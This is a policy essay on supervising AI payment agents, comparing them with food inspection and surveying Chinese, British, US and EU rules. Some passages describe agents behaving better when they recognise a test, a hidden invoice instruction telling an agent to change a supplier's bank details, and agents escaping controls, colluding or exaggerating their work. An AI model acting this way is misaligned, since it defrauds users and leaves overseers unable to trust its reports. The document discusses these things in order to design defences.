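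An assessor can look for the effect by running the same tasks with and without clues that they are a test. If the agent behaves better with the clues, its ordinary score is suspect. Matching scores are only weak reassurance, because the agent may have recognised the test both times. Tasks based on real customers' sessions, with the personal details replaced, would be harder to recognise as a test than tasks set in a shop with invented products and implausibly generous sellers. A spending limit enforced by the bank stops an excessive payment whether or not the agent thinks it is being watched.

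## What food inspection shows about checks after approval

Food safety rules rely less on an initial test than driver licensing does. A café can pass its first inspection and make people ill a month later because the fridge has broken or the trained cook has left, so inspectors keep coming back. AI agents change at least as often as cafés do. Providers replace the underlying models, users connect new accounts, and anyone with access can rewrite the instructions.

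### How food control works

Most food businesses must first register so that the authorities know where they are and who runs them, although many places exempt people who sell small amounts of home-made food. Registration in the EU generally involves no test. Businesses that process meat, fish or other animal products often also need approval, which officials give only after a visit.

The business then has to work out how its food could hurt someone. The standard method is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The food company Pillsbury developed it in the 1960s for American astronauts, because testing enough of the finished food to be sure it was safe would have used up most of it. A critical control point is a step where the business can prevent a hazard or reduce it to a safe level. For chicken in a restaurant, that step is cooking. The critical limit in the US model food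 code is 165°F (74°C). The cook monitors the temperature with a thermometer, and the corrective action for an undercooked piece is to cook it longer. The business also checks that the thermometer works and keeps records for the inspector.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most food other than meat and poultry, must inspect each high-risk domestic facility at least every three years and the rest at least every five, according to *Food Safety*, a report by Congress's auditor, GAO. The Georgia Virtue's *FDA lags on food safety inspections due to COVID-19 backlog* reports 17,000 high-risk facilities and 58,000 others. Keeping to that schedule would take about 17,300 inspections a year, but the FDA averaged 8,353 from 2018 to 2023. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall. Bloomberg Law reports that the FDA neither inspected nor tried to inspect 7% of the high-risk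 facilities due for a visit in fiscal 2019, and 49% in fiscal 2021. Officials also blamed years of understaffing. A law requiring regular inspections of AI agents could fail in the same way if nobody paid for the inspectors.

Slaughterhouses get continuous inspection. Staff of the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, examine every animal before slaughter and every carcass afterwards. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2019) explains that these staff can slow or stop the production line. The closest equivalent for an agent is a check on every payment before the money is sent.

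But an inspector can't see *Salmonella* on a carcass, and FSIS has been putting more weight on how well each plant controls its process. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026) proposes to let some pork plants set their own speed as long as they keep that control. The current limit is 1,106 pigs an hour (FSIS, *Constituent Update*, 2026), or one every 3.3 seconds. Since July 2026, inspectors no longer have to cut open lymph nodes routinely, partly because handling the meat may spread bacteria (The National Provisioner, 2026). A pilot that FSIS announced in June lets poultry plants measure *Salmonella* at several stages of production. An agent's payments can be similarly hard to check, because a payment to a fraudster can look exactly like a payment to a supplier. The checker needs something to compare the payment with, such as the bank details on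 file.

An inspection can have several outcomes. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, describes the rules in Las Vegas, where inspectors give five demerits for a violation that directly threatens customers' health and three for a less serious one:

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 0–10 demerits | A grade |
| 11–20 demerits | B grade and another inspection within 15 business days |
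| 21–40 demerits | C grade and another inspection within 15 business days |
| More than 40 demerits, or an imminent health hazard | Immediate closure and a fee |
| Same critical or major violation twice running | One grade lower |

Restaurants must post their grade where customers will see it on the way in. Closing a business stops it from selling more bad food, while a recall deals with the food it has already sold. The seller usually starts the recall and uses batch numbers to trace the food.

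### A hazard plan for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a furniture company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, matches each one with a purchase order and sends the payment. A short hazard plan might look like this, with limits chosen for illustration:

| Control point | Hazard | Critical limit | Monitoring | Corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's bank details | A fraudster substitutes another account | No payment to a new account until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number already on file | Payment software compares every account number with the confirmed list | Hold the payment, restore the old details and look for other payments to that account |
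| Matching the order | The company pays for goods it never ordered or received | Invoice within 2% of an approved order, with delivery recorded | Accounting software compares the three records | Return the invoice to the employee who placed the order |
| Duplicate check | The agent pays the same invoice twice | One payment per supplier and invoice number | Accounting software searches past payments | Hold the second payment; if it has gone, ask for a refund and search for others |
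| Release of money | A fault or an attack produces many bad payments | $5,000 per payment and $20,000 a day across all accounts | The bank keeps the running total | Refuse the payment, suspend the agent's access and review everything it has paid since the last check |

Suppose a fraudster copies a timber supplier's invoice and adds hidden instructions for the agent to change the supplier's bank details. If the agent obeys, the payment software holds the money because no employee has confirmed the new account. The finance manager then phones the supplier, learns that its account has not changed, and checks whether the agent altered any other supplier's details.

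Like a spending cap, these limits have to be enforced outside the agent. A critical limit also has to be measurable, and nobody can measure whether an agent followed an instruction to "watch for suspicious invoices" or a cook followed one to "cook the chicken thoroughly." The company also has to test the controls. Each month an employee could submit a fake invoice with a new account number, and compare 50 paid invoices with the original orders.

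An inspector could check this plan by reading the records and trying to exceed the limits, without understanding the model. But the plan covers only the hazards that someone thought of. If a dishonest employee invented a supplier, approved an order and recorded a false delivery, the agent would still pay the supplier's invoice.

### Whether restaurant grades prevent illness

The best-known evidence for public grades comes from Los Angeles County, which began issuing grade cards to restaurants in January 1998, two months after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. An A required at least 90 points out of 100. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change. Scores rose by 5.3% where cities made restaurants display the cards. Revenue rose by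 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and fell by about 1% at C-grade ones. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had not affected its revenue.

The most influential finding, by Jin and Leslie, was that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell 20% after Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades. They estimated the fall by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-borne illness with other digestive disorders. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades.

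*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reproduced the result but showed that it probably had another cause. The study extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and, as a placebo test, applied the same model to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy at the time. The estimated "effect" there was about the same. In 1998, reported *Salmonella* infection rates fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

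The likely explanation is an outbreak in Southern California in the mid-1990s, which researchers traced mainly to a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded by testing for *Salmonella*, vaccinating hens and adopting HACCP food-safety plans, and infections were falling before Los Angeles issued its first grade card. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) still found a decline relative to central and northern California, but no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, considered this unlikely because the drop was just as large across the region in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors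 had had time to visit most of Los Angeles County's more than 20,000 restaurants. After adding data from 1993 and 1994 and correcting the model, they found no evidence that grades had reduced hospital admissions.

The reanalysis is more convincing because the original method finds an effect even in places where nothing changed. Grades may still help elsewhere. Food Safety Magazine reports that after New York City required restaurants to post grades in 2010, *Salmonella* infections there fell by 5.3% per year compared with the rest of the state. But something else may have changed in the city at the same time, as it did in Los Angeles.

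Grading restaurants could not have cleaned up the egg ranch that supplied them. Similarly, if hundreds of shopping agents use one faulty model, inspecting each agent would be a slow way to find the fault, and only the model's developer could repair it.

### Inspectors who disagree and restaurants that prepare

Even trained inspectors often disagree about the same conditions. In *Does Peer Review Work?*, Ho (2017) randomly assigned half of the food inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle, to inspect restaurants in pairs one day a week for 16 weeks. The paired inspectors scored each restaurant separately and disagreed about 60% of the time. Ho describes two inspectors who saw the same Caesar dressing made with raw eggs and disagreed about whether it was a violation.

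The pairs discussed their differences, and the department used the results to train them. In more than 28,000 solo inspections, the trained group recorded 17–19% more violations than the control group. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, so the group became more consistent.

When 28 violation points meant failure in New York, some inspectors gave an average of 15 and others an average of 50. Ho also cites a study of more than 120,000 inspections there, in which a restaurant's score at one routine visit barely predicted its score at the next. *Fudging the Nudge*, which analyses more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, recommends adjusting scores for each inspector's strictness and suggests publishing the chance that a restaurant would get an A on a future day.

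In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) also found that food inspectors cite fewer violations as their working day goes on, and more after visiting a place that did badly. They estimate that better scheduling could reveal 11% more violations. Software that scores an agent's payments would not be affected by fatigue, but people would still have to decide whether a purchase matched a vague instruction.

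Grade boundaries can also distort scoring. After Los Angeles introduced its cards, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie concluded that inspectors were probably overlooking violations to give them an A. In 2017 the county added a three-point penalty for restaurants with more than one four-point violation. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, found that where the new penalty could lower a restaurant's grade, some inspectors became 46% more likely to record a violation as the less serious kind. Assessors of agents may face the same temptation at the pass mark, especially if the provider pays them. A regulator could look for an unusual number of agents just above the pass mark and have a second assessor rescore some of them.

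Restaurants also behave better when they expect a visit. Inspectors in Las Vegas often check several restaurants in the same casino or shopping mall on one trip, so only the first is taken by surprise. Makofske compared 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants and found that the same restaurant received 21% more demerits, and 31% more citations for critical violations, when it was inspected first. The difference was mainly in faults that staff could fix quickly.

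Like a restaurant that knows an inspector is coming, an agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and it can do so immediately. An inspector could get around this by checking a random sample of payments the agent has already made for real customers, without announcing in advance which days the sample will cover.

### When approval should lapse

New models, tools or instructions can make a test result out of date. In July 2025, a change to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it deals with a user) led xAI's chatbot Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments, according to GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*.

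The strictest rule would end approval after any change. At the prices in the previous section, running 30,000 trials to renew it after every weekly update would cost between about $40,000 and $3.4 million a year. The rule would also delay repairs. An agent with a known security hole might have to keep using the old model, or stop work, until an assessor had tested the new one.

Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A high-risk system then needs a new assessment. A business that makes such a change to someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. This could apply to a customer who gives an agent new powers, but few payment agents are likely to count as high-risk. The EU's general rules on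 consumer products also use the term, but they exempt people who modify a product for their own use.

It is hard to decide whether a change is substantial. The provider makes the first judgement and has a reason to call a change minor. Small changes can also add up, so the provider should compare each new version with the one the assessor approved, not just with the previous one.

The third approach comes from medical software, which the FDA also regulates. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes in brain scans could use a plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals, provided its accuracy stayed above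 an agreed level, but not to make it diagnose tumours as well.

The three rules would treat changes to the furniture company's agent differently:

| Change | Any change ends approval | Substantial modification ends approval | Change plan agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider switches to a newer model | Approval ends, even if the new model is safer | Approval ends if the switch was unplanned and affects compliance | Approval continues if the new model passes the agreed tests |
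| The company lets the agent issue refunds | Approval ends, if the regulator finds out | Approval probably ends, because the agent has a new purpose | Approval ends unless the plan covers refunds |
| An employee tells the agent to stop matching invoices with orders | Approval ends, as it would after a corrected typo | Approval ends if it relied on that check | Approval ends, because the plan requires matching |

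A change plan seems best for model updates. It could let the provider switch models if the new one passes the original tests, including the attacks, and then runs for a week with 1% of customers. The provider would have to return to the old model if more than one payment in 5,000 needed reversing. New access to money or records should end approval automatically, because the original test did not cover it. A change plan's weakness is that the provider runs the tests itself, so inspectors would need to check that it ran them and did not discard the failures.

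### Model deployment cards

The system cards that developers publish with new models mostly report tests run before release. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose adding "model deployment cards", which would report how models behave in use. The idea came from a workshop in August 2026 with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies.

Each card would have two parts. The external part would cover customers' use, including misuse, successful and failed attempts to get around safeguards, and how often the model cheats or exaggerates what it has done. The internal part would cover the developer's own use, including attempts by agents to escape their controls or collude with each other. It might also say how many employees have access to the model's weights. Companies could publish a card every quarter and show the more sensitive figures only to auditors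 or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues expect the cost to be modest because developers already have most of the data. They would start with voluntary cards, hoping that once one company published them, others would feel pressure to follow. GovAI similarly proposes regular reports on whether models follow their developers' published rules.

Cards like these would help a regulator see whether a model's behaviour was getting worse, but they would not be enough to supervise payments. A figure for the whole model could hide a fault in one shopping agent that uses it. The cards would also be published only once a quarter. The product in the earlier example, which makes 2,500 bad purchases a week, could make about 32,500 between one card and the next, at a cost of $6.5 million. Providers would need to report serious faults within days.

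Comparing companies would also be difficult. In King County, recorded violations rose because inspectors got better at finding them, with no sign that restaurants had become dirtier. A provider that looks hard for bad payments will report more of them than one that waits for complaints. A useful card for a payment agent would therefore state how many payments it made, how many of them customers disputed or reversed, and how the provider looked for errors that nobody had reported.

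### What logs reveal, and what they cost

A log can help an inspector work out why a reported incident happened. A good log for a payment agent would record the user's instruction, the pages and messages the agent read, each command it sent, who approved the payment, and which model and system prompt were in use. In Matt Robb's case, such a log might show whether Muse exceeded a limit on its authority or never had one.

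Incident reports are most useful for large products. Suppose an agent makes 2.5 million payments a day, gets one in 10,000 wrong, and customers report a tenth of the errors. The provider would receive about 25 reports a day. If an update tripled the error rate, it would receive about 75, and could notice the problem on the first day. A company that pays 40 invoices a day would see one error about every 250 working days at the original rate, and one every 83 after the update. The company might need years to be sure that anything had changed. Small businesses would therefore have to rely on their providers to combine reports from many customers.

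Logs can also reveal errors that nobody reported, but someone has to read them. By the rule in the previous section, an inspector would need to check 30,000 randomly chosen, independent payments and find no errors to show that the error rate was below 1 in 10,000. Nobody would have to invent test scenarios, because the payments are real, but at two minutes each the checks would take 1,000 hours. That is feasible for a product with millions of users but far too much for a corner shop.

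The loss of privacy may be harder to accept. A shopping agent's log can reveal its user's illnesses, debts and home address. It also contains messages from people who never agreed to use the agent, such as the buyer of Robb's keyboard. Hadfield and colleagues suggest giving each agent an identifier that does not name its principal, and leaving sensitive data with a neutral third party that would disclose it only through a legal process after harm had occurred. This would protect people's privacy well, but it would prevent the random checks that could reveal unreported errors.

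Inspectors could start with each payment's amount, payee category, spending limit and type of approval, which are enough to identify payments that broke a fixed rule. To check whether a purchase matched what the user wanted, inspectors also have to see the user's instruction, and they could ask a random sample of users for permission to read it. Users who agreed might differ from those who refused, so the results would be less reliable than if everyone in the sample had agreed.

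### Recalls and suspensions

A food recall depends on knowing which ingredients went into which products. Hadfield and colleagues propose something similar for agents, an "agent bill of materials" that lists the models inside an agent, the tests it has undergone and its provider. Suppose a developer discovers that one version of its model obeys hidden text in PDF invoices. The bills of materials would show which agents use that version, so the agents' providers could turn off payments or go back to an earlier model the same day.

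That would stop new losses, but a recall also has to deal with the payments already made. Each provider would search its logs for PDF invoices that the faulty version had handled, warn the customers and ask banks to return the money. Without a record of the model version behind each payment, a provider would have to check every payment or guess. Some of the money would be gone, just as customers have usually eaten some of the food by the time a recall begins.

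When only one deployer is at fault, for example because it removed the limit on daily payments, a regulator can suspend that company's agent without affecting the provider's other customers. Less serious failures could lead to a lower spending limit and a prompt second inspection, which is also what follows a B or C grade for a restaurant in Las Vegas. A restaurant closed there needs another inspection before it can reopen. A suspended agent should likewise have to pass a new test before it can make payments again. The test should include unfamiliar versions of the failure that led to the suspension, so that the provider can't pass by correcting only the original example.

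## Who would grant permission, and who already does

No major economy has a single office that licenses AI agents to make payments, change records and sign contracts. China, Britain, the United States and the European Union are each adapting an existing institution. A fifth option is a "regulatory market", in which the government would license private companies as regulators.

| Issuer | What the applicant submits | Who examines it | What the applicant gets | How the applicant can lose it |
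|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's payments association | A report before launch, after an evaluation and security tests | Mainly the member that reports | No licence, but it can launch once it has reported and passed its tests | The central bank can act against its payment licence |
| Britain's financial regulator | A business plan and details of its capital, controls and managers | The regulator's staff | Permission for the firm to carry out specific financial activities | The regulator restricts or cancels the permission |
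| US register with private certifiers (proposed) | The provider's details, and evidence about the agent | A private certifier | An entry in the register and a certificate | The certifier or the agency withdraws its part |
| EU product assessment | A technical file and a signed declaration | Usually the provider itself | The right to sell a high-risk system with a CE mark | An authority orders the provider to fix, withdraw or recall it |
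| Regulatory market (proposed) | Whatever its chosen private regulator requires | That private regulator | The private regulator's approval | The private regulator withdraws approval, or loses its own licence |

### China's payments association

On 24 August 2026 the state-backed Payment and Clearing Association of China issued a convention on payments by AI agents, effective the same day. The association wrote it under the guidance of the People's Bank of China, the central bank. Caixin Global's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) describes the convention as the country's first such industry guidelines.

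Agents were already handling payments on a large scale. 吴 (2026) reports in the *People's Daily* article *智能体支付应用迎来行业自律公约！如何给AI支付立规矩* that the payment company Alipay had announced 300 million agent payments by May. In July the card network UnionPay, with 15 commercial banks, announced bank cards for AI agents. The industry self-regulation convention described in the article covers association members whose agents deal with online shops and similar services and then start and carry out payments, with the user's authorisation and in line with what the user really wants.

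The association distinguishes three stages of agent payment. In the first, the agent only assists. In the second, it pays by itself under conditions set beforehand, and in the third, it does so under much more general conditions. 杜 (2026) explains in *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地*, a report for the financial news outlet Yicai, that members must report to the association before they offer the public an agent of either autonomous kind. They must also pass business assessments and security tests, and evaluate whether the service works, is technically safe and is ethical. They also need human support, risk monitoring, an emergency plan and a way to roll the service back. An analyst quoted in the report thinks most products are still at the assisting stage, so these requirements may affect few of those 300 million payments.

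This trigger threshold depends on the agent's autonomy and has no minimum transaction value. It would cover an agent allowed to buy cinema tickets below a set price, but not one that fills a basket and waits for its user to pay.

The convention's "know your agent" principle extends the checks that banks already make on their customers. *严防越权支付行为，探索建立KYA机制！智能体支付应用自律公约正式出台* (张, 2026) reports that members should explore sorting the agents that connect to their payment systems into high, medium and low risk. They should look at where an agent's model comes from, how the agent identifies itself, what it has permission to do and how it behaves. Members should also cap transactions and work towards tamper-proof evidence of the user's authorisation, the model's decision, the payment instruction and the risk checks. A bank could use this evidence to tell whether an agent had misread its instructions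 or the user had changed their mind.

The examination is the weak point, because the association's explanation sets no maximum error rate and does not require an independent assessor. The Chinese word for the report, *bàobèi*, normally means notifying an authority for its records rather than asking for its approval. A member whose agent sent one payment in 100 to the wrong person could therefore decide that this was acceptable, report the agent and launch it. The association would at least know that the product existed, information that most regulators lack about agents today.

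The convention is a form of self-regulation, which the association calls "soft", rather than a law. Several of its duties are only to "explore" a mechanism. But the association's members are banks, payment companies and clearing institutions that already need licences, and the central bank helped to shape the text. Members who ignore it would risk trouble with the authority that supervises them.

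Binding law also covers some of the same conduct. The law firm Han Kun (2023) explains that under the State Council's regulation on non-bank payment companies, authorities can confiscate a company's illegal gains and fine it up to five times that amount. For some misconduct, they can also hold the company's controlling shareholders accountable. Moving a customer's money without authorisation could break this regulation, though failing to report an agent to the association would not automatically do so.

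A startup that builds agents may not belong to the association, but the convention still affects it indirectly by reserving the core work of handling accounts, processing transactions and settling payments for licensed institutions. The startup therefore needs a licensed partner, and under the convention whoever provides the payment service is responsible for the safety of the user's money. If the startup's agent empties an account, the customer can turn to the payment company, so the company has good reason to check the agent before connecting it. It might also refuse small developers altogether for the same reason. The convention forbids exclusive deals and forced bundling that restrict users' choices, but that ban doesn't oblige a payment company to accept an agent it considers risky.

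Firmer rules may follow the convention. Four days after it appeared, Caixin Global's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC's Eye* (2026) reported that the central bank was urging the financial sector to agree on unified rules and standards for payment agents. China has also used industry pacts to address other risks from agents. In July, 31 internet companies, including Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, were the first to sign one on personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

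### Three tiers of decision

The convention covers only payments. China's broader policy is in the Implementation Opinions on agents, which the internet regulator and two other government bodies issued on 8 May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation. The Opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make autonomously. The user must be able to know about the autonomous decisions and overrule them.

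The Opinions do not assign particular actions to these tiers. In Matt Robb's keyboard sale, a sensible division would have let Muse answer questions about the keyboard autonomously, required Robb's authorisation before Muse accepted a price, and let only Robb decide whether to give out his address. The right to overrule an agent is also of little use once a bank transfer has gone through, so for payments it would need a delay or a way to get the money back.

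The tiers do not exactly match the convention's three stages. An agent that pays under preset conditions is using authorisation its user gave in advance, so its payments seem to belong in the middle tier, even though the association calls them autonomous. A company could satisfy both documents by having the user set a price limit and a list of shops. It is less clear how specific the conditions must be, since an instruction such as "buy whatever the household needs" is a kind of authorisation but leaves nearly every decision to the agent.

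The Opinions also divide agents by where they are used. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the authorities will decide which uses to allow and can require filing, testing and recalls. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the government will rely more on companies' own assessments, reports, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors. They put agents that detect credit card fraud under financial services, but online shopping and bill payment under consumer products, so a shopping agent could arguably count as either sensitive or lower-risk. The Opinions are a policy document, so they set no penalties, and ministries still have to turn them into rules.

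One proposal in the Opinions could eventually cover record changes and contracts too. The government wants to explore platforms where agents would register a digital identity, declare what they can do and list their certificates. A hospital or land registry could then look up an unfamiliar agent before letting it change records. The platforms would only register agents, so the hospital or registry would still have to decide for itself whether the certificates were good enough.

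### Britain licenses the firm

On 23 November 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The FCA does not offer a licence for agents, so a company has to work out whether its agent carries out a financial activity that already requires authorisation. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require it. A business can't avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider.

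A company that wants authorisation as a payment institution sends the FCA a business plan, a description of its services and evidence that it has enough capital. The company also explains how it will protect customers' money and manage risks, and names the people in charge so that the FCA can check whether they are fit for the job. The FCA normally has three months to decide on a complete application. Providing payment services without the necessary authorisation is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The FCA can also restrict an authorised firm's activities or cancel its permission.

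Whether an agent provider needs to apply for authorisation depends on how the money moves. If its agent instructs transfers directly from customers' bank accounts, the provider is probably offering a "payment initiation service", which requires authorisation. If the agent only asks an authorised wallet company to pay, and that company gets the customer's approval, the provider may be able to rely on the company's permission. Two agents that look the same to a shopper could therefore need different permissions. An agent can also come under regulation later, for example when an update lets a budgeting assistant move savings between accounts. The FCA says it will keep assessing these services as they change.

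An authorised firm and its senior managers remain responsible for its agents, whether the firm built or bought them. According to Albu, firms must show that they understand how autonomous their systems are and what risks and controls they involve, in real time and under stress. They must also comply with the Consumer Duty, an FCA rule that requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. A bank that launched a payment agent without a spending cap would find it hard to argue that an oversized payment was unforeseeable.

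But the requirement to "avoid foreseeable harm" does not set a threshold for launch. Two banks could test the same agent, find that it sends one payment in 5,000 to the wrong account, and reach opposite conclusions about whether to launch it. The FCA helps firms with testing, and its *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from its AI Live Testing programme and a "sandbox" for experiments. Taking part in either helps a firm find problems but does not certify its agent.

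Relying on senior managers may also work less well as agents improve. In January 2026 the FCA launched the Mills Review, led by its executive Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. Mills asked what "reasonable steps" a manager could take to control a model that might be updated every week and contain parts the firm doesn't control. A manager who approved one version in March can hardly vouch for the twelfth version in June, but can be responsible for the controls around it, such as payment limits and a way to return to the previous version.

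The FCA's authority is also limited to finance. It could take action against a firm whose agent made unauthorised transfers, but a dispute about a second-hand keyboard, a leaked address or an agent's change to a patient's allergy record would normally be outside its remit. Extending the British approach to all high-power actions would require health regulators, land registries and others to do similar work, or a new regulator for everything they do not cover.

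Banks and shops may end up deciding some of these cases themselves. The FCA asks firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent, and what they might be liable for if they do. They also need to work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. A bank that refuses every agent avoids the liability but may lose customers to banks that accept them.

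### An American register with private certifiers

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a US Senate bill, would require providers of consumer agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and would give private certifiers a role in checking them. Unlike British financial regulation, the bill would cover Robb's keyboard sale, because it applies to tools that communicate as well as those that make payments.

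The bill has not yet become law. If it does not do so before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Under this division of work, the FTC would not need to hire enough engineers to test every agent, and certifiers could specialise in, say, travel bookings or company accounts. But the bill does not settle who is liable when a certified agent causes a loss. In the keyboard sale, a court might hold Robb liable because Muse was acting for him, or Meta because it supplied Muse. If a certifier had approved Muse without testing whether it disclosed addresses, the buyer might want to sue the certifier too. Meta would probably cite the certificate as evidence that it had been careful. If the law treated certification as a complete defence, providers would have equally strong reasons to get certified and to look for the least demanding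 certifier.

Private certification has gone wrong before. TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display and told the public that it rechecked those sites every year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of skipping the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

The seals may even have pointed people towards worse websites. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared certified sites with others, using independent ratings of whether they sent spam or distributed unwanted software. He found that 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites. TRUSTe's requirements were easy to meet, and a dubious site had more to gain from a seal than a well-known shop did. A register of certified agents could have the same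 problem if certificates were easy to get and well-known companies did not need them to win customers.

### When an agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as products. Providers of "high-risk" systems must meet detailed requirements before selling them, but the category depends mostly on what a system is for. The Act lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. AI also counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside assessment, or if it is itself such a product. The power to spend money, edit a database or sign a contract does not alone make an agent high-risk.

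| Agent | Would it normally be high-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Buys shoes for its user | No | Shopping is not a listed use |
| Pays a company's suppliers | No | Paying invoices is not a listed use, whatever the amount |
| Decides whether a person can have a loan | Yes | The list includes checks on a person's creditworthiness |
| Screens job applicants and sends contracts to the winners | Yes | The list includes recruitment; the contracts make no difference |
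| Updates a company's ledger | No | Bookkeeping is not a listed use |
| Updates patients' medical records | Usually not | It could be if it also helps to diagnose or treat patients and counts as a medical device |
| Decides who receives a state benefit | Yes | The list includes decisions by public authorities on essential benefits |

An agent for a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess, and does not significantly influence the decision. For example, a recruiter's agent that sorts applications into folders by date might be exempt. An agent that builds a profile of each applicant would be high-risk, as is any system that profiles people for a listed use.

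Even high-risk agents are usually assessed by their own provider. The provider of a loan agent must set up a risk management process, test the agent's accuracy and security, arrange human oversight and write a technical file. It then checks its own work, signs a declaration that the agent complies, adds the CE mark and enters the agent in an EU database. Some biometric systems and many regulated products need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. For other high-risk systems, a public authority might not see the file until the agent is on sale. The authority can then demand corrections or order a recall. Fines for breaking these requirements can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

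These requirements were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendments also postponed the requirements for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For now, an agent that decides on loans can operate without this assessment, although data protection and consumer credit law still apply.

Some duties were not postponed. Providers of AI systems that deal directly with people must design them to make clear that they are AI, unless that is obvious. If Robb's buyer had been in the EU, Muse should not have been able to write "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account without some sign that it was software. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks from those models. Their assessments could uncover a fault shared by thousands of shopping agents.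 But this second duty concerns very large-scale risks, and meeting it doesn't show that any particular agent can be trusted with a bank account.

### How badly the AI Act fits agents

The Act is often criticised for assuming that every system has a fixed purpose, when a general agent might both book flights and sort job applications. It partly addresses this by defining a system's purpose according to the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a provider that markets its agent for recruitment can't describe it to the authorities as a general assistant. A business that puts an ordinary agent to a high-risk use the provider did not intend also takes on the provider's duties. A company with lawyers can manage this, but a small shop owner who asks a general assistant to rank six applicants for a weekend job is unlikely to realise that they may have become the provider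 of a high-risk AI system.

The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, which weakens another criticism, that human oversight becomes impossible once an agent takes thousands of actions a day. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and the overseer must be able to interrupt the system safely. A bank that enforces a daily limit, holds unusual payments for review and has a working off-switch could probably meet this requirement without having someone check every payment.

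The list of high-risk uses is harder to defend. The European Commission can add to it without a new law, but it must consider how autonomously a system acts, how many people it could affect and how easily someone can correct the result. Similar measures would make a good trigger threshold for agents. But a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Losing €3 million because an agent paid a fraudster is serious for a company, but it probably isn't one of those harms. The EU would have to amend the Act itself to cover high-power actions in general.

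More outside assessment might not solve the problem either. The EU has long used outside assessors, called notified bodies, for medical devices. One of them, the German company TÜV Rheinland, checked the quality system of the French breast implant manufacturer PIP. It announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008 in advance, and it did not examine the company's purchase records, which might have revealed that PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010.

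The EU's highest court decided in 2017 that the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had no general duty to make surprise visits or inspect the manufacturer's records, though it had to act on any evidence that a device might not comply. The German woman who brought the case lost, but French courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The EU has since required surprise audits of medical device makers. An assessor of payment agents would need a similar power to make surprise checks from the start.

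### Regulatory markets

Hadfield, who made the early case for registering agents, has also proposed a more ambitious role for private companies. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), written with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry self-regulation is not accountable to the public. Under its proposal, the government would decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators that show they can achieve it. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, but could choose which. The regulators would compete by finding cheaper and better ways to reach the government's target.

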